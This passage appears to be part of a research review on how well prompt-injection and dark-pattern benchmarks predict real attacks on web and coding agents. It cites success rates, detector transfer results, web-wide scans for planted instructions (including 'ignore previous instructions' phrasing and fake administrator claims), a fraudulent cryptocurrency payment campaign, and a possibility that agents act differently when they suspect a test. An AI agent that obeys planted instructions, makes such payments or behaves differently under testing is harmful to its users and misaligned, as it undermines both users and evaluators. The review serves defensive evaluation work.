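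The software around the model also affects the success rate. Only 22.4% of 456 successful attacks worked again when replayed with the same models in two commercial coding agents. Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, so the change of software may not explain the whole drop. Spending limits can also lower the rate. By the judge's count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but many of its runs had stopped early because they reached a cost limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as a sign of security.

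Before comparing two published rates, a reader therefore needs to know:

- what the attacker could see and change, and whether they could revise the payload
- which tasks and attack intents the cases cover, and in what proportions (MIRAGE's average depends heavily on this mix)
- whether the researchers chose cases where attacks were already known to work
- whether the agent saw the payload in every run, and what happened to the runs in which it didn't
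- whether success means a first step, a finished action or a lasting change, and whether partial successes count
- who or what decided, and how often people agreed with those decisions
- how often the agent took the attacker's action on clean runs, which is unknown for MIRAGE
- how many attempts each case allowed, and whether the rate is an average or the best result
- which agent software the model ran in, and with what limits on steps and cost
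- how many runs and separate tasks the rate is based on, and its margin of error
- how often the agent finished the user's task

Comparing success rates from WASP and MobileWorldSafety can be misleading without knowing their test settings and counting rules. The highest completion rate in WASP is o1's 16.7%, and the highest attack success rate (ASR) in MobileWorldSafety is Gemini-3-Pro's 66.9%, so Gemini-3-Pro appears four times as vulnerable. If both rates count only finished attacks and include every case, they are 16.7% for o1 and 53.5% for Gemini-3-Pro. If they also count attacks that the agent started but didn't finish, they are 85.7% and 61.3%, and o1 looks more vulnerable. Neither comparison can show which model is safer, because the models faced different tasks, payloads and judges.

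## Do benchmark results predict what happens with real content and deployed agents?

A success rate that is accurate for a benchmark's test pages may not hold in a real shop. Researchers can check by running the same agents on artificial and real content and comparing the results. Nobody seems to have done this for planted reviews, but researchers have done it for manipulation by the site itself, where the site misleads its visitors.

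### 600 invented pages and 100 real ones

Dark patterns are page designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. For example, a flower shop might pre-tick the box for premium shipping and charge everyone who doesn't untick it. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six web agents on 700 tasks that contain such designs.

Gemini models generated the websites for 600 of the tasks from descriptions of real dark patterns. People checked the results and threw out almost 70% of them. The other 100 tasks use saved copies of real websites. Agents explored live sites to find these, another model flagged suspicious designs, and people confirmed each one. A design succeeds if the agent takes the action the design promotes, whether or not the agent also does what the user asked. Every agent tried every task ten times.

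The two sets contain different mixes of designs. Those that quietly add costs or products make up 45% of the real set but only 15% of the generated one. The middle column below adjusts for this by applying the results for each kind of generated design to the mix in the real set:

| Agent | Success of designs on generated pages | Same, adjusted to the real set's mix | Success of designs on real pages |
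|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 77% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 70% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 69% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 65% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Magnitude | 68.3% | 70% | 67.5% |
| o3, in Browser Use | 59.6% | 57% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 40% | 33.4% |

On average, the designs misled agents 71% of the time on generated pages and 66% on real ones. Adjusting for the mix of designs lowers the figure for generated pages to 68%, so the mix explains most of the gap. This calculation is rough because some kinds of design appear only four to six times in the real set. The paper's summary gives a rate of over 70% for both sets, but on real pages only GPT-4o's rate was that high.

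GPT-4o was the easiest agent to mislead on both the generated and the real pages, and o3 was the hardest. The other four agents ranked differently on the two sets, but the real set is too small to rank them, because their rates on it are within about three points of one another and each has a standard error of about three points.

Cuvin and colleagues made a control version of each generated page by removing the manipulative design. On these pages the agents finished at least 98.7% of tasks and never took the unwanted action, so the designs caused the failures. The real pages have no controls, because the researchers couldn't cleanly remove a design from somebody else's website. An agent might have chosen some of the promoted options even without the manipulative design, as with the taps in MIRAGE.

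The close match in overall rates may also be partly luck. A generator that wrote more obvious tricks, or reviewers who kept different ones, could have produced a rate of 40% on the generated pages. DECEPTICON shows that generated pages can produce rates close to those on real pages, but not that they usually do.

Some of the paper's other findings, including one about model size, come only from the generated pages. As the Qwen2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the designs' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. But the share of runs in which the agent reached the user's goal also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. The smallest model neither took the promoted action nor reached the goal in about half of its runs, so larger models may take the promoted action more often partly because they get far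 enough to encounter it. Nobody has repeated this experiment on the real pages.

This evidence applies to planted reviews only by analogy, because site owners create dark patterns and a customer writing a review can't, for example, preselect a box on the checkout page. Most dark patterns also contain no instructions to the agent. The closest category to planted reviews is fake social proof, which includes dubious testimonials and false claims about an item's popularity. Only six of the 100 real tasks use it.

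### The same tricks on live shopping sites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) combines real websites with controlled manipulation. A custom browser extension inserts dark patterns into live pages as they load. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 sites, including Amazon, Domino's and Booking.com. Only the tester's browser shows the altered page, so the experiment doesn't mislead other shoppers.

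The researchers also checked whether the insertions looked genuine. They asked 29 people to do 10 to 20 shopping tasks each, without mentioning dark patterns. Afterwards, 25 said they thought the pop-ups and offers came from the websites. The other four suspected the researchers, one because the designs looked alike on different sites. The participants were young and shopped online every week, so they knew what such sites usually look like.

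SusBench and DECEPTICON had similar results for tricks that rely on the agent overlooking something. Agents avoided preselected options and hidden information less than half the time. The results differ for more obvious pressure. Fake social proof on DECEPTICON's generated pages succeeded between 60% and 94% of the time, depending on the agent, while agents in SusBench avoided it more than 85% of the time.

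A likely reason is that the agent has to resist different things in the two benchmarks. One SusBench example shows a line of false social pressure above two buttons, "Start free trial" and "No, thanks". The user never asked for a trial, so the agent has a clear reason to decline. In one DECEPTICON task, the user asks for the best air fryer. The agent has to decide what "best" means, so a false claim about the products has more influence. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the results of StakeBench and AutoDojo, where attacks were more successful when users left more to the agent's judgement. The agents' software also differed.

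If this is right, an attack's category is a poor predictor of its success rate on another benchmark, even when both benchmarks use convincing pages. To predict how often attacks on a shopping agent would succeed, a benchmark would have to match how much freedom users give the agent as well as what the attacker writes.

A benchmark of planted reviews could borrow SusBench's method. A browser extension could replace one review on a live product page with a planted one in the shop's own style, and leave everything else as real customers see it. The drawback is that products can sell out and sites can change between runs, as sometimes happened in SusBench.

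### Injection detectors that fail on the next benchmark

Another way to test whether benchmark results are predictive is to see if they hold on a second benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did this for 15 detectors of planted instructions. Developers often choose a detector by its benchmark score.

Liu took test text from three benchmarks: BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline and contains no attacks, so Liu used the 62 attacker instructions from InjecAgent to add some to product names. The attacker's access is realistic because sellers write product names on a real marketplace, but the attack text is crude.

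To make the detectors comparable, Liu set each one to raise a false alarm on 1% of the harmless texts in each benchmark and measured the share of attacks it caught. The last column shows false alarms at each detector's normal setting.

| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench product names | False alarms on AgentDojo, normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
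| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |

The detector that ranked first on BIPIA misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's τ to compare the detectors' rankings across benchmarks; it is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only 15 detectors, a value of 0.28 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

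Training data explains PIGuard's result. Its developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA and on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but they presented those instructions as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's reply. When attacks were placed in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those that used the 53 familiar instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine, so training on the instructions didn't help it detect them in an unfamiliar setting. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, apparently had no training examples in common with any of the three benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on text that looks like an agent's input.

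False alarms were much more predictable. The detectors' rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed at 0.67. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged even the message "Password updated", and stopping every task that contained flagged text would have blocked 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. A shop can measure false alarms before launch by running a detector on its own product pages, with no attacks added.

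These are transfers from one simulation to another, and real web pages are messier than either. Liu notes that placing the attacks in reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors. But if a score doesn't carry over between two simulated shops or offices, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a real one.

### A simulator that predicted 92% when the answer was zero

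Some researchers replace the language model with a simpler program that imitates it, which costs less and gives the same result every time. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how much such an imitation can differ from a real model.

In computer security, companies use language models to read logs of activity on their networks. An intruder can write parts of those logs, for example by typing an instruction into the username box of a login page. Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on three tasks: classifying an event, summarising it and recommending a response. They ran all 48 combinations, each with 120 hostile log entries, on GPT-4o-mini and on a simulated analyst whose success rates they had set from earlier studies of prompt injection.

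The correlation between simulated and actual success rates was 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. The typical error was between 22 and 30 percentage points. The simulator was most wrong about plain orders to ignore earlier instructions, which it predicted would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence. GPT-4o-mini never followed them. By contrast, a false claim to be a security administrator made the model label 68% of hostile entries as harmless.

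Some of the simulator's predictions were accurate. It predicted that fake formatting that made a log entry look finished would succeed in 95% of undefended summaries, and the rate against the model was 96%. Its main fault was that it repeated outdated findings from earlier studies of older models. Benchmarks with fixed payloads, such as AgentDojo's templates, can go out of date in the same way.

The comparison used a real model, but a program generated the logs, and the study covers only one model at one point in time. Other simulators might do better, but the result is a good reason to check any simulator against the model it stands in for.

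### The same attacks in other software

Developers often test a model in simpler software than their customers use. INFUSE's main tests ran in a basic research agent called Mini-SWE-Agent, and only 22.4% of the successful attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried again in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, worked there too. The share varied by model:

| Model | Software for the second run | ASR in the research agent | Successful attacks tried again | Worked again | User's tasks finished in the second run |
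|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Code | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Codex CLI | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

These results don't show that commercial software stops more than three-quarters of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues retried only the attacks that had worked at first, so their test could show a fall in successful attacks but not a rise. Some of those attacks might have failed on a second try even in the original software, and some of the attacks they didn't retry might have worked in the commercial software.

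GPT-4o-mini's results may have another explanation. It finished at most a fifth of its users' tasks in the commercial agents (last column), and a model that can hardly operate the software may never open the file containing the payload, or may fail to carry out the attacker's task. This seems less important for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished more than half of their users' tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest model to attack in the research agent, but attacks that succeeded against it worked again more often than those that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. With only 25 attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5's true share of repeat successes could be anywhere from 14% to 48%, so this doesn't establish a new ranking. Still, a buyer can't safely assume that a model's rank in one agent will be the same in another.

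### What people have planted on the web

Field studies look for attacks that already exist. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known attack phrases. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then checked the matches to remove articles and tutorials that only discuss prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

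Site operators planted 80.6% of these themselves. Another 17.6% were in content that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The last two groups, which are the closest to a planted review, cover 2,185 pages, or about one in 550,000.

The researchers found more examples with two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. Few resemble the attacks in benchmarks. The most common wording is an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others are meant to protect a site's text from reuse or to expose bots, which many people would consider self-defence. About 1,500 promote a product, person or source, including 502 that demand a positive review. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions.

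Most of the instructions are also invisible to people. When the researchers opened the pages three months later, they could confirm only 236 as visible to a visitor. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss nearly all the rest, while one that reads the page's code might read them.

These counts have two gaps that matter for reviews. They leave out most social media, because Common Crawl contains little from sites that require a login. They also leave out instructions that don't use phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because those were the search terms. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions are direct attempts to replace the model's task, with little subtle persuasion, but their method was unlikely to find subtle instructions. It would have missed a well-written hostile review of the kind MIRAGE is meant to imitate.

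Google also searched Common Crawl for a report published in April 2026. It used phrase matching to find candidates, then a Gemini model and human reviewers to check them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, efforts to keep AI agents away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or tens of thousands.

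The definition of an injection can greatly change the count. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are technical notes that a server sends along with a page. Only a few of the 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents were hostile, and the scan found 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had counted 5,408 injections in headers, partly because they accepted every header that contained one of the phrases they looked for. Reviewers can't write headers, so neither count is strong evidence about planted reviews.

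### How often real payloads work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 instructions picked at random from those they had found. They gave 13 models the page surrounding each instruction, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Small models reached 8.0% in that format. The two closed commercial models followed the instruction in five of 800 runs across all formats.

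This 1.6% rate shows that the old phrases mostly fail on a simple task. It doesn't establish that benchmarks exaggerate, even though many report rates of 25% to 50%, because the models here only wrote summaries and could not buy anything or transfer money, and most of the payloads were crude. The pages also came from an ordinary crawl, where most authors were targeting scrapers rather than shopping assistants. Input length matters too, since a quarter of runs in which models received the complete server response ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

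Security firms have reported attacks aimed at agents that can take actions. In July 2026, Zscaler described two live campaigns, a payment scam and a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. It built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it on the sites in an isolated environment. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that four of the 26 models Zscaler tried made the fraudulent payment. One of the four was Llama 3.3 70B, according to Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*.

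The 15% figure is a share of models, not of attempts that succeed. Most people don't use an agent built on an older Llama model with access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler also looked for victims and found that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ETH that the site asked for, according to SC Media. The scam was real and could work on some agents, but there was no sign that it had taken money from any of them.

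Other reports count techniques or payloads. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 used data from its own security products to classify what attackers want and how they write payloads. It identified 22 techniques, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes ten payloads that another research team, X-Labs, verified on live sites, including attempts at fraud and theft. Both lists can help someone choose which attacks to put in a benchmark, but a list of techniques doesn't show how often attackers use them.

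Researchers have shown that deployed products can fail. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Like the six documented attacks that Chang and colleagues analysed, these cases prove that an attack is possible, but we can't estimate a success rate from them because researchers publish their successes and rarely count their failed attempts.

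### From a success rate to harm

A benchmark estimates one part of the risk to users. The expected loss for one user of an agent is roughly:

loss = pages read × share of pages with a payload × P(the agent obeys, given that it reads the payload) × average loss per success

Web searches estimate the second term, and benchmarks estimate the third. An agent that read 100 random pages a day from the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched would come across a planted instruction about once every three and a half years, and one in a listing or comment about once every 15 years. At that rate, the attacks would cause little harm even if they usually succeeded.

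Agents don't read pages at random, though. Shopping sites had more planted instructions than most other kinds of sites, even among the most popular sites. A marketplace seller can put a payload in front of everyone who looks up a popular product, and the archive would miss it if the platform blocks crawlers. Attackers also had little reason to target shopping agents when few people used them, so the frequency in 2025 is a poor guide to a year when millions do.

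The last term is the least known. Companies that operate agents can best estimate it, since they can see what their agents read and did, and hear from customers who lost money. Google's April report counts attempts on the web but gives no rate for attacks on Google's own agents. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a post from the same month, that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". The statement is frank, but customers can't tell from it how often the defences fail.

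A developer's own test results would only partly fill the gap. They can cover the finished product with all its defences, which most academic benchmarks can't, but they still measure success per attempt rather than harm per user.

### Do agents notice that they are in a test?

Benchmark results would also be misleading if agents recognised the tests. An agent that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also decide that nothing real is at stake and follow an instruction it would otherwise refuse. There seems to be no published measurement of either effect for prompt injection benchmarks.

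The closest results concern different questions. SusBench tested whether people, but not agents, took the inserted designs for real. MIRAGE and AgentHazard had models look for altered screens, which shows what a model can detect when asked, not what it suspects while shopping. Khodayari and colleagues found that commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs. A user would want an agent to notice an attack on a real page, but noticing doesn't guarantee safety, since in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

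A model's training data may also include the benchmark. Liu guarded against this by including a Llama model whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release. This safeguard isn't available for models trained after a benchmark's release. Such a model could learn to resist AgentDojo's standard attack template without getting any better at resisting an attack in a new review.

DECEPTICON provides weak evidence that artificial pages don't make agents more careful. Agents fell for slightly more tricks on its generated sites than on the real ones. But the real pages were saved copies, the two sets used different tricks, and neither set contained planted instructions.

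Researchers could test this directly with SusBench's extension. They could show an agent the same hostile review on a live product page and on an artificial copy of that page, with the same products and request, and compare how often the agent obeys the review. They could also read the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although it may suspect one without writing that down.
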